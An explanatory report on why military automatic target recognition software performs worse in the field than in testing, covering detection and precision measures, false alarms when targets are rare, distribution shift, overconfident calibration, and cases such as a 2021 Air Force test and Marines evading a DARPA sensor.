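# Why military target recognition has performed worse in the field than in testing

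## Tests, exercises and combat as measures of target recognition

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military term for software that searches images or other sensor data for objects such as tanks, missile launchers and aircraft, and labels what it finds. Engineers have worked on these programs, called recognizers here, since the 1960s, at first using hand-built rules and statistical tests and later using neural networks trained on labeled examples. Recognizers have repeatedly done worse in exercises and combat than earlier test results or their makers' claims suggested. It is hard to establish how much worse, and why, partly because those reporting results often measure different things.

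### What a recognizer takes in and puts out

Schachter notes in his engineering textbook *Automatic Target Recognition* (2020) that people analyze video very well until they tire or lose concentration. Target recognition software exists largely to relieve them of searching, and most of the systems he describes leave the final decision to a person.

The textbook's opening chapter, *Definitions and Performance Measures*, describes the traditional design. The input is an image, such as one from a thermal camera or radar, and side information. For a camera on a helicopter, the side information is the aircraft's position, altitude and speed, the time, a terrain map and the laser-measured range. A prescreener searches the whole image for patches that stand out from their surroundings, such as a warm patch on cool ground. A classifier then rejects the patches that resemble rocks or bushes and assigns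 the rest to categories. The output report gives each object's position in the image, its latitude and longitude, one or more labels and an estimated probability. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely that probability matches how often the label is right.

Recognizers label objects at several levels. Detection means reporting that an object of military interest is at a certain spot. Classification puts the object in a broad category, such as tank or truck, and identification names the particular type, such as the T-72 tank. A recognizer can be good at detection and poor at identification, so a score for one is a poor guide to the other. Definitions also vary between programs. In one American program on telling armed people from unarmed ones, engineers counted a person on foot as "identified" once the software had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not lumber or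 a farm tool. Identifying an object's type also does not establish whose side it is on, since both NATO members and their adversaries have owned T-72s.

Even for detection, testers need a rule for what counts as a hit. They count one when the reported location is within a set distance of the true one, or when the reported outline overlaps the true outline by enough pixels. Loosening the rule raises the score without any change to the software.

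### What "80 percent accurate" can mean

Suppose testers divide ten square kilometers of ground into 1,000 equal tiles and park one vehicle in each of 100 tiles. Three recognizers search the ground, and each makes at most one report per tile.

| Recognizer | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False reports | Empty tiles without a report | Detection probability | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
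| A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| B | 80 | 20 | 180 | 720 | 80% | 31% | 80% |
| C | 20 | 80 | 5 | 895 | 20% | 80% | 91.5% |

Detection probability, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real targets that the recognizer reports. For A, it is 80 of 100. Precision is the share of reports that are real targets, which is 80 of 100 for A but only 80 of 260 for B. The false alarm rate is the number of wrong reports per unit of searching, such as a square kilometer, an image or an hour. It is 2 per square kilometer for A, 18 for B and 0.5 for C. Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of all answers that are correct, including the empty tiles that the recognizer rightly passed over.

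The makers of all three could truthfully advertise "80 percent", but B would send its users to an empty field more than twice as often as to a vehicle, and C misses four vehicles in five. Accuracy is the least useful of the measures when most of the ground is empty, because a program that never reported anything would score 90 percent here. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a terrorism predictor that is 99.99999 percent accurate but useless because it always answers that no attack is coming.

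A score of 80 percent can also refer to classification alone. If A gives the right type for 64 of the 80 vehicles it finds, its maker can claim 80 percent correct classification, because engineers usually divide by the number of objects classified. But A has found and correctly classified 64 percent of all the vehicles parked on the range.

All of these numbers depend on how the software is set. A recognizer typically gives each candidate a score and reports only the candidates above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms. Software that reported a target at every pixel would have a detection probability of 100 percent, so a detection probability is almost meaningless without a false alarm rate. Engineers therefore plot detection probability against false alarm rate over the whole range of thresholds, in a receiver operating characteristic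 curve.

Those curves show engineers how likely the software is to label a vehicle an enemy tank when it is one. An operator who sees that label needs to know how likely it is to be true, a probability called precision. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, built alternative curves for this purpose, arguing that precision is more useful to the user. But precision measured in one place may not hold in another, because the same software has lower precision wherever real targets are rarer.

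People count false alarms differently. A rock that software mistakes for a target in a video can count as 30 false alarms a second, or one, depending on the rule. Very low false alarm rates are also nearly impossible to confirm. To verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometer, testers would need to know every vehicle in an area nearly the size of Connecticut, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*.

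### Who sets the scene and who knows the answer

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its specification while it is still being built. The developer or a government test team runs it, and often both do at different times. In the simplest form, the developer trains the software on part of a collection of images and tests it on the rest. Both parts may come from the same place and the same week, in which case the test images resemble the training images far more than battlefield images would. Published papers mostly rest on tests that the developers ran themselves, according to Schachter; buyers deciding whether a system is ready to deploy rely on blind tests and independent field tests.

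Competitions between developers do not eliminate bias. One competitor may have built the sensor, and another may have influence over the test site, the target list or the performance requirements.

Testers on a range know which vehicles are present and where, because they placed them and may have fitted them with satellite-navigation transponders. No other setting offers knowledge this good. But a transponder gives a vehicle's position, not the pixels it fills, so an image analyst draws the outline by eye, and parts of a vehicle at the same temperature as the ground behind it are invisible in a thermal image. *Definitions and Performance Measures* therefore treats the answer key for real images as expert opinion. Testers may also excuse the software from finding certain targets, such as vehicles that are mostly hidden, out of range or under camouflage netting. These exclusions are reasonable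 for checking a specification, but they remove from the score the vehicles that an enemy would try to present.

In an operational test, ordinary military users operate the system under conditions meant to resemble war. In the United States, an operational test agency separate from the developer plans and runs the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, requires these agencies to keep a set of test data that developers never see and to include examples unlike those used in training. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected system behavior. A test on stored images cannot measure this. The manual came long after the Patriot losses of 2003 and the first use of Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition program begun in 2017. Even in operational tests, the testers choose the scenes and know where the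 vehicles are, and the "enemy" crews follow a plan.

Exercises exist mainly to train units and commanders. Military planners choose the scenarios for their training value, and a recognizer may be one of many new tools that a unit tries out. The opposing side usually hides and maneuvers with some freedom, which makes an exercise less predictable than a scripted test. The organizers know, at least roughly, where both sides' vehicles were. But to score the recognizer, someone must compare that record with the software's reports afterwards, and a unit busy with the exercise may have neither the staff nor the reason to do so. The public often gets only an officer's impression or a single percentage without the counts behind it.

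In combat, the enemy does much to shape the scene, and there is no complete record of the targets present. An analyst can go back to the video and check whether a reported truck was a truck, so a unit can estimate precision from a sample of reports. Detection probability is much harder to estimate because it requires knowing how many targets were present, including those that neither the software nor any person noticed, such as a gun that stayed hidden throughout the war. Strike footage may also show a vehicle on fire without showing whether it was a decoy. Combat therefore yields the poorest measurements, although it is the setting that matters most. Schachter calls all test measures "ballpark predictions" of performance in combat and leaves the final measure of effectiveness to the battlefield.

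### Operating conditions and distribution shift

Engineers use the term operating conditions for everything that might affect how well a recognizer performs. These include the state of the target (a turret turned sideways, battle damage, an engine that has just been running), the surroundings (background, weather, a nearby tree line), the sensor and its viewing angle, and the software's settings. Careful testers group images by condition, such as day and night, and score each group separately.

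Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a recognizer and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Statisticians call this kind of shift covariate shift. How often a picture x turns up, written p(x), changes, while the chance that the right label for that picture is y, written p(y|x), stays the same. The software then has to label pictures for which its training included few examples or none.

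A shift in conditions between test and field can lower a recognizer's score in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is a change in how often each condition occurs. Suppose that a recognizer finds 90 percent of vehicles by day and 50 percent by night, and that three quarters of the vehicles in the test appeared by day. The overall detection probability is 80 percent, but a unit that flies only at night will get 50 percent. The software performs exactly as it did in the night part of the test, but a buyer who relied on the average would be misled. The second is a condition that the test left out. If the test had contained no night images, its score would not have been evidence about night performance.

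Tests leave out some mundane conditions. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor, and the vibration of the aircraft. Tests also leave out the way opponents change tactics once they learn what the software can do. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that performance tends to change as the operating environment changes, and advises testers to keep monitoring a model after it enters service.

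### What a valid comparison requires

Showing that a recognizer did worse in the field than in testing requires comparable measurements from both. The software must be the same version with the same threshold. Developers often retrain recognizers and sometimes compress them to fit on smaller computers, and the Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider the effects of compression. The task must also match, including the level of labeling, the list of targets, and whether a civilian truck of a military model counts as a hit or a false alarm. Both figures must use the same measure and the same rule for a hit, and in both places somebody must know what was really there.

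The operating conditions may differ, since the comparison is usually meant to measure their effect. If nobody recorded them, however, the comparison can show that performance fell but not why. To attribute the fall to darkness, for example, an investigator needs to show that performance drops at night and recovers by day with everything else held steady. The number of attempts also matters, because a drop from eight hits in ten attempts to five in ten could easily be luck.

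Public sources seldom contain such a pair of measurements. More often they support one of three weaker comparisons.

One way to compare test and field performance is to set a seller's claim against a unit's report. Sellers describe their products favorably and choose the conditions of the demonstration. The seller and the unit may also be counting different events. Missile engineers estimate the probability that a single shot destroys its target by multiplying the probabilities of detection and of a hit by the reliabilities of the missile and the weapon. With a detection probability of 0.9, a hit probability of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, the product is about 0.62. A seller who quotes the 90 percent detection probability and a soldier who sees 62 percent of his shots succeed can then both be right, even if recognition is no worse in the field.

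Another method compares the machine with a human analyst. This can show which of the two a commander should prefer for a task, but it does not by itself show that the machine performed worse in the field than in testing, because the machine may have done worse than a person in the laboratory too. The comparison is often uneven; for example, the software may receive finely graded images at 120 frames a second while the person watches coarser video at 30. If the analysts' own labels serve as the answer key, the score measures agreement with the analysts, so the machine is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with them.

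The remaining comparison is between a requirement and a result. A requirement is the level of performance the buyer asked for, whether or not anyone has measured a system reaching it. If a contract calls for 90 percent detection and a unit in the field gets 60 percent, the system has not met the requirement, but field conditions may not be the cause. If the same software had already scored 60 percent on the test range, the buyer accepted a recognizer that never met the requirement, and more realistic testing would only have confirmed a shortfall already on record.

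## How rare targets and large search areas multiply false alarms

A recognizer's reports can be far less trustworthy in the field than in testing, even if the software, the sensor and the look of the vehicles are the same. Each patch of empty ground gives the software another chance to raise a false alarm, and a real search area usually has many more empty patches per vehicle than a test set does.

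### Precision depends on how common targets are

Suppose that software examines N image patches and that a share s of them hold a target. It reports the target patches with detection probability D. It also wrongly reports a fraction F of the patches without a target, which engineers call the false-positive rate. The software then makes D × s × N true reports and F × (1 − s) × N false ones. N cancels out of the precision, the share of reports that are true:

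precision = (D × s) / (D × s + F × (1 − s))

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, use this formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, to study classifiers used where the objects of interest are rarer than in the test. They observe that s affects precision but not D or F. D is calculated only from patches with targets and F only from patches without them, so neither rate changes with the mix of patches.

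Dividing true reports by false ones makes the dependence easier to see:

true reports / false reports = (D / F) × (s / (1 − s))

The first factor describes the recognizer and the second describes the place where somebody uses it.

A hypothetical recognizer has a detection probability of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On a test set of 1,000 patches with a vehicle and 1,000 patches of background, it would make 900 true reports and 10 false ones, so its precision would be 900 out of 910, or about 99 percent.

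A unit then uses the same software to search 100 square kilometers, each containing 1,000 vehicle-sized patches. Of these 100,000 patches, 50 hold a vehicle and 99,950 do not. The software finds 45 of the vehicles and raises about 1,000 false alarms, which is 1 percent of 99,950. Its precision is 45 out of 1,045, or about 4 percent.

In both the test set and the search area, the software finds 90 percent of the vehicles and mistakes one empty patch in a hundred for a vehicle, so D / F is 90 in both. But the test set has one empty patch for every target patch, and the search area has 1,999. The software therefore makes 90 true reports for every false one on the test set, and about 22 false reports for every true one in the search area.

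The number of false alarms also depends on patch size. At 1,000 patches per square kilometer, each patch is about 32 meters wide, which leaves plenty of room around a tank. If the patches were 10 meters wide, there would be 10,000 per square kilometer, and the same 1 percent false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms over the whole area. Engineers usually match the patch to the average size of a target, but *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls the resulting number of opportunities for a false alarm an imprecise concept. Counting false alarms per square kilometer, a unit that also appears in reports on Project Maven, avoids the problem, and by that measure the imaginary recognizer raises about 10.

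### What a higher threshold buys

The unit can raise the threshold, which removes false reports but also some true ones. The table gives five made-up points on the imaginary recognizer's curve of detection probability against false alarms per square kilometer. The second row is the setting used so far.

| Threshold | Detection probability | False alarms per km² | True reports in 100 km² | False reports in 100 km² | Precision in the search area | Precision on the balanced test |
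|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 96% | 50 | 48 | 5,000 | 1% | 95% |
| Low | 90% | 10 | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 99% |
| Medium | 80% | 1 | 40 | 100 | 29% | 99.9% |
| High | 60% | 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the unit raises the threshold from low to medium, it misses five more vehicles but gets 900 fewer false reports, or 180 fewer for each additional vehicle missed. With the next increase, it misses ten more vehicles and gets only 90 fewer false reports. To get back to roughly the precision of the balanced test, the unit would have to miss 30 of the 50 vehicles.

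The choice of threshold depends on how much time a unit can spend checking false reports. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to look at each report, checking them all takes almost nine hours at the low threshold, 70 minutes at the medium one and 20 minutes at the high one. A unit hunting for a few missile launchers might accept the nine hours, but one that needs to fire within minutes could not.

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, trained a neural network to find air-defense missile sites, compounds up to about 250 meters across, in satellite images. They tested it on images of 94 Chinese sites and, for each site, four background images taken 5 kilometers away. At a confidence threshold of 50 percent, the network reported 96.7 percent of the site images and 0.3 percent of the background images as sites. With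 one site for every four background images, this gives a precision (the share of reports that are real sites) of about 99 percent.

The team then searched 88,643 square kilometers of southeastern China, cut into 19.7 million overlapping images. Expecting an unmanageable number of false reports, they raised the threshold to 99 percent. The network still flagged 9,278 images, which a second program grouped into 2,079 candidate sites. Several independent searches put the number of real sites in the area at 16, and 15 of those were among the candidates, which gave the list a precision of 0.7 percent.

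Four people who had never analyzed satellite images worked through the list in 42 minutes on average, or just over a second per candidate. Three students, each with about 700 hours of experience, searched the area without the network and took about 60 hours on average. The novices found 86 percent of the sites and the students found 85 percent, and about 95 percent of the sites each group reported were real. The list saved a great deal of work even though more than 99 percent of its candidates were wrong, because the wrong ones were easy to dismiss. But the sites were large, fixed structures in peacetime images. A warm shape under trees takes longer to judge, and if a unit has to send a drone to check each one, a thousand false alarms may be more than it can handle.

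People who check reports also reject real targets. The novices rejected about one of the 15 real sites on average, and one novice rejected four. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), a paper on forecasting uncommon events, describes how frequent false alarms also overload staff, reduce their trust in the system and may lead them to ignore true reports.

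Engineers can also add processing stages after the prescreener to remove more false alarms, as Dudgeon and Lacoss explain in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993). Their colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a radar system that works this way. Each stage can also discard real targets. The network reported the 16th missile site with 99.999 percent confidence, but the grouping program discarded it as an isolated detection, so it never reached the novices.

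A unit can also search less ground. If other intelligence narrows the imaginary search to 10 square kilometers that contain 40 of the 50 vehicles, the same recognizer at its low threshold finds 36 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. Its precision rises from 4 percent to 26 percent. Two units with identical software could therefore accurately report very different results if one searches suspected positions and the other sweeps open country.

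### Why test sets conceal the problem

Targets cost more to photograph than background, so developers tend to keep every target image and only a sample of the background. Brabec and Machlica (2018) warn in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* that precision measured on such a set is too high if targets are rarer in use. On a balanced set, the threshold also appears to matter very little. In the last column of the table above, precision stays between 95 and 100 percent at every setting, so a buyer looking only at that column would choose the very low threshold, which in the field produces about 100 false reports for every true one.

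Tests on pre-cropped images remove the search. Each small picture already has a vehicle or a chosen piece of background in the middle, and the software only has to sort them. These tests are useful for comparing classifiers, but the pictures do not add up to an area of ground, so they cannot be used to calculate false alarms per square kilometer. Cropping can also make detection look better than it would be in a real search. Marcum and colleagues left 361 valid missile sites out of their worldwide collection because the launch pads would not fit in the picture size the network could take. Targets are also not centered in a real search, so the team trained the network on shifted copies of the Chinese sites.

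Tests on whole scenes can also mislead if testers chose the scenes because they contained targets. Suppose the 50 vehicles all stand on one square kilometer of a test range. The imaginary recognizer finds 45 and raises about 10 false alarms, so its precision is 83 percent. The number of vehicles and the rate of false alarms per square kilometer are the same as in the 100-square-kilometer search, and the only difference is that the test leaves out the empty ground.

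Testers can avoid this problem without knowing how many targets the user will face, by reporting the curve of detection probability against false alarms per square kilometer, along with the amount and kind of background they searched. A user who expects one vehicle in every two square kilometers can then calculate the precision to expect. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against the share of targets. Kerns built a similar plot into his spreadsheet for comparing recognizers. Users enter the lowest, most likely and highest number of each target in the area.

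The calculation depends on an accurate false-positive rate, and measuring a low rate requires many background patches. If the imaginary recognizer at its high threshold were tested on only 1,000 patches, it would probably make no false reports. But that result would also be statistically compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 percent, which would mean 300 false reports in the search area instead of 10. The missile-site network's reported rate of 0.3 percent amounts to about one error among 376 background images. The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent at the stricter threshold of 99 percent. The two figures cannot both be right for the same network and images, because raising a threshold can only remove reports.

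Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding test images to match the share of targets in the field, as some testers do. They took a standard collection of photographs in which one in 1,000 showed a particular kind of lizard, and discarded other photographs at random until the share was one in 100. They did this 30 times, and the measured precision varied considerably between the resulting sets, although each had about 5,000 pictures. It is better to keep all the background images, measure the two rates and put the expected share of targets into the formula.

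### What rarity cannot explain

The formula predicts how far precision should fall if only the share of targets has changed. Detection probability should stay the same in that case because, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) notes, it does not depend on the ratio of targets to background. If the imaginary recognizer finds 25 of the 50 vehicles instead of the 45 expected from its test result, adding empty ground cannot be the cause. The vehicles may look different from those in the test, the sensor may be worse, or the test may have left out the hard cases.

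When targets are rare, the way people respond to false alarms can lower detection. A unit that moves from the low threshold to the high one to reduce its workload will find 60 percent of the vehicles instead of 90 percent. Tired analysts may also dismiss true reports, so the unit misses vehicles that the software found. An investigator needs the threshold setting and the software's raw reports to recognize either case.

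Rarity also does not explain a rise in false alarms per square kilometer. A square kilometer of countryside has about 1,000 empty patches whether it contains five vehicles or none. If the rate rises from 10 in the test to 40 in the field at the same threshold, the software is mistaking more empty patches for vehicles because of something about the background or the sensor.

Precision alone cannot show which of these causes is responsible. Suppose the unit finds that 1 percent of the reports are real, when the formula predicted 4 percent. The software may have found 45 vehicles and raised about 4,500 false alarms, which would mean its false-positive rate had risen from 1 percent to 4.5 percent. Or it may have raised the expected 1,000 false alarms but found only 10 vehicles, which would mean its detection probability had fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent. The unit could tell these cases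 apart by counting the reports, since there would be about 4,500 in the first and 1,000 in the second. But if both rates had changed, it would also need to know how many vehicles were in the area, which it seldom knows in combat.

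## Changed sensors and scenes, and confidence that stays high

When a recognizer finds a smaller share of the vehicles in the field than in testing, or raises more false alarms per square kilometer at the same threshold, the images usually differ from those it was trained on. The software still performs the same calculation, which produces both its answers and its confidence scores, so the scores can stay high while the answers get worse.

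### Why accuracy falls

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and training adjusts the numbers in it until the network labels the training pictures correctly. The network can learn any pattern of pixels that separates launchers from trucks in those pictures, including one that holds only for a particular camera or place. Training does not favor the features a person would pick, such as a gun barrel or a row of road wheels. If every launcher in the training set stands on concrete and every truck on grass, the network can score perfectly by telling concrete from grass.

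A change of viewing angle alters these patterns drastically. From the side, a missile launcher shows its wheels, its cab and the long profile of the missile, while from straight overhead it is little more than a rectangle with a shadow. A new sensor changes the resolution, contrast and noise even at the same angle. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example of networks that misclassify vehicles because they rely on image noise rather than shape. Faults can have the same effect as a new sensor. Hodge and colleagues mention a worn mounting that lets a camera vibrate, and a program that expects temperatures in Celsius but receives them in Fahrenheit. Backgrounds differ too, and Project Maven's recognizers lost accuracy between regions and seasons. A cold launcher under a tarpaulin also looks little like a warm,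 uncovered one.

Some of these changes fall outside the range of use that the developers planned for. Others fall within it, but the training data cover them badly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its range, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may never have learned that sign from the few training images that show it. Similarly, a unit that uses a recognizer at an angle outside the specification is misusing it, but if the recognizer fails on a vehicle in the specification, the unit has received less than the buyer paid for.

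### Why confidence need not fall

Many networks calculate a raw score z for each category and then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of category k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3) + …)

Suppose a clear side view of a launcher produces a score of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "background". The formula gives "launcher" a probability of 94 percent. An overhead view might produce much weaker scores of 1, −2 and −3, but the probability of "launcher" would still be 94 percent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. It divides 100 percent among the listed categories, leaving nothing for "unlike anything in the training set".

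Confidence can even rise as the software goes wrong. Imagine a thermal recognizer that uses only one measurement, d, the number of degrees by which a patch is warmer than the ground around it. In the training set, vehicles were about 10 degrees warmer and rocks about 2 degrees warmer, so training put the dividing line at 6:

probability of a vehicle = 1 / (1 + e^(6 − d))

The formula assigns a 98 percent probability of "vehicle" to a vehicle 10 degrees warmer than the ground beside it. After a sunny afternoon, a rock 20 degrees warmer than the shaded ground beside it gets more than 99.999 percent. The probability rises with distance past the line that separates vehicles from background, and the rock is farther past that line than the real vehicles were.

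In other cases the scores do fall, but the operator cannot tell. If a screen shows only reports above 80 percent confidence, those that drop below the threshold disappear and the rest still show high scores. The operator sees fewer reports, which could also mean fewer targets. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, call this failing silently. They note that badly degraded images may produce few detections or none, often with high confidence that nothing is there.

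### Measuring calibration

A recognizer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Perfect calibration is impossible in practice, according to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and researchers therefore measure how far a model departs from it. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) writes it as:

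ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and conf(b) is the group's average confidence. The table gives invented results for 100 reports from a test and 100 from the field.

| Average confidence of group | Reports in group | Correct in test | Gap in test | Correct in field | Gap in field |
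|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0 points | 16 (40%) | 30 points |
| 90% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 5 points | 30 (50%) | 40 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 percentage points in the test and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36 points in the field. Average confidence is 82 percent in both, but the share of correct reports falls from 79 percent in the test to 46 percent in the field.

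Calibration is different from accuracy. A recognizer that was right 46 percent of the time and always reported 46 percent confidence would have an ECE of zero. Its reports would be no more accurate than those in the field column, but operators would know to check each one.

Rare targets can spoil calibration even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in the test. Suppose a patch deserves 90 percent confidence on a test set where half the patches hold a vehicle. Patches with a vehicle are then nine times as likely as empty patches to look like this one. In a search area with 1,999 empty patches for every patch with a vehicle, the same evidence justifies a confidence of 9 / (9 + 1,999), or about 0.4 percent. Unless somebody adjusts the software for how rare vehicles are, it will still give 90 percent.

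Experiments on ordinary photographs show that calibration error can become large when the images change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that calibration got worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly held up. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55 percent when networks trained on photographs were given hand-drawn sketches. Its correction method often brought the error below 15 percent. Switching from photographs to sketches is a harsher change than most changes of camera, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

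Newer image models seem to stay better calibrated when images change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that they tend to be underconfident on familiar images, and that their calibration error shrinks as the images become more corrupted. Accuracy still falls, and confidence rises relative to accuracy as it does in older models, but this partly cancels the newer models' initial underconfidence. A military buyer could not count on this without testing for it.

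### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions, with a sensor viewing one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The testers then switched to a different sensor that searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that its stated confidence was 90 percent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

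Taken at face value, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points. The 90 percent was the program's confidence, not its accuracy under the earlier conditions, which Defense One does not report. The test therefore shows severe overconfidence, but not how far accuracy fell. Simpson also did not say how many images the test used, or whether "accurate" meant the share of missiles found, the share of reports that were correct, or something else.

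The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers cannot tell from the published account which change caused the wrong answers. The testers would have had to change one at a time, for example by flying the original sensor at the near-vertical angle. Simpson's explanation fits the wrong answers well, since a program trained on few or no near-vertical images has little basis for recognizing targets from that angle. It fits the program's high confidence less well. Adding near-vertical images would probably have improved the program's answers at that angle, but it would not have lowered its confidence at other unfamiliar angles.

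This kind of missing data is hard to obtain. Defense One notes that developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from any direction, while pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get. Armed forces may have many images from one viewpoint and very few from others. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images derived from real ones.

Later retellings have changed the story. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, gave 25 percent as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the surface-to-surface missile to a surface-to-air missile, perhaps because Defense One mentions surface-to-air missiles elsewhere in its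 article. It also called the 90 percent a "confidence interval", which is a range around an estimate rather than a stated probability of being right.

### The Marines and the DARPA robot

In a trial by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the targets changed the conditions, rather than the people running the test, as in the Air Force case. DARPA's Squad X program was developing ways to warn infantry squads of approaching people. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described the trial to Paul Scharre for Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts that a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected.

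The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). Eight Marines approached, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind fir branches. The articles do not describe how the other three approached.

The training data showed people walking upright in plain view, but not people in other postures, mostly hidden behind an object, or trying to avoid detection. The result is unlikely to be bad luck. Even a system that detected only half of ordinary walkers would have a 1 in 256 chance of missing eight in a row, if each detection were independent. Some of the Marines moved in pairs, which makes a run of misses somewhat more likely, but not enough to change the conclusion.

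Neither article reports how often the system detected ordinary walkers, so the trial provides no measure of a drop in performance. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the trial was an early prototype test and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The robot also gave no warning that it was failing, because a system assigns no confidence score to a person it does not report.

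### Estimating accuracy without labels

Measuring a model's accuracy or calibration requires correct labels, which field images seldom have. Several papers from 2026 describe ways to estimate accuracy from unlabeled images, but all of these methods need some assumption about what has changed. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that the same images and outputs are compatible with many different sets of correct labels.

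Importance weighting recalculates the test score after changing how much each of the developer's labeled test images counts. If night images make up a quarter of the test set but all of the field images, each night image gets a weight of four and each day image a weight of zero. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method relies on the correct label for a given image staying the same. The labeled set must also include the new condition, so the method can't estimate performance on near-vertical images of missiles if the set contains none.

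A simpler method uses the model's average confidence on the field images as an estimate of its accuracy. For the Air Force program's near-vertical images, the estimate would have been about 90 percent, but the program was right about a quarter of the time.

Zang and colleagues explain why average confidence tends to underestimate error. Suppose a radar detector learned from data in which half the cells, the small patches of sea that the radar examines, held a ship. In rougher water it labels 90 of 100 cells as ships and 10 as empty, each with 95 percent confidence, so the estimated error rate is 5 percent. If only 50 cells really hold a ship, at least 40 of the 90 ship labels are wrong, and the detector has mislabeled at least 40 percent of the 100 cells. The estimate is too low because it compares the detector's probabilities only with the detector's own labels. Zang and colleagues prove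 that no other set of labels fits those probabilities more closely, so comparing them with any other set would give an error estimate at least as high.

Their alternative compares the probabilities with the mix of labels in the training data, here 50 ships and 50 empty cells. It pairs each output with one of those labels so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. In the example, 60 outputs pair with a label that agrees with them, each with a mismatch of 0.05. The other 40, all ship outputs, have to pair with "empty" labels, each with a mismatch of 0.95. The average mismatch is 0.41, so the estimated error rate is 41 percent. A variant counts the pairs whose mismatch exceeds a threshold set on labeled data, which keeps a few extreme outputs from distorting the estimate.

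Zang and colleagues tested the methods on recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast at Yantai, made over three days in November 2022. The 71 recordings covered a range of sea conditions and included two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target. The team trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error rates, calculated so that conditions with high error rates count as much as those with low ones.

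| Method | Target or no target | Four target types and no target |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Share of answers below a confidence threshold | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| Matching to the training mix | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| Matching, with a cost threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The confidence-based methods did worst where the detectors were failing most, which is when a warning is most useful. The matching methods did much better, but the test suited their main assumption, which is that the field has the same mix of targets and empty cells as the training data. In military searches the mix is often different. The imaginary recognizer that searched 100,000 patches for 50 vehicles made about 1,045 reports and was wrong on about 1 percent of all patches. If its training set had been half vehicles and its outputs were confident, the matching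 method would have estimated an error rate of about 49 percent. Engineers could enter the real share of vehicles instead, but in combat they rarely know it.

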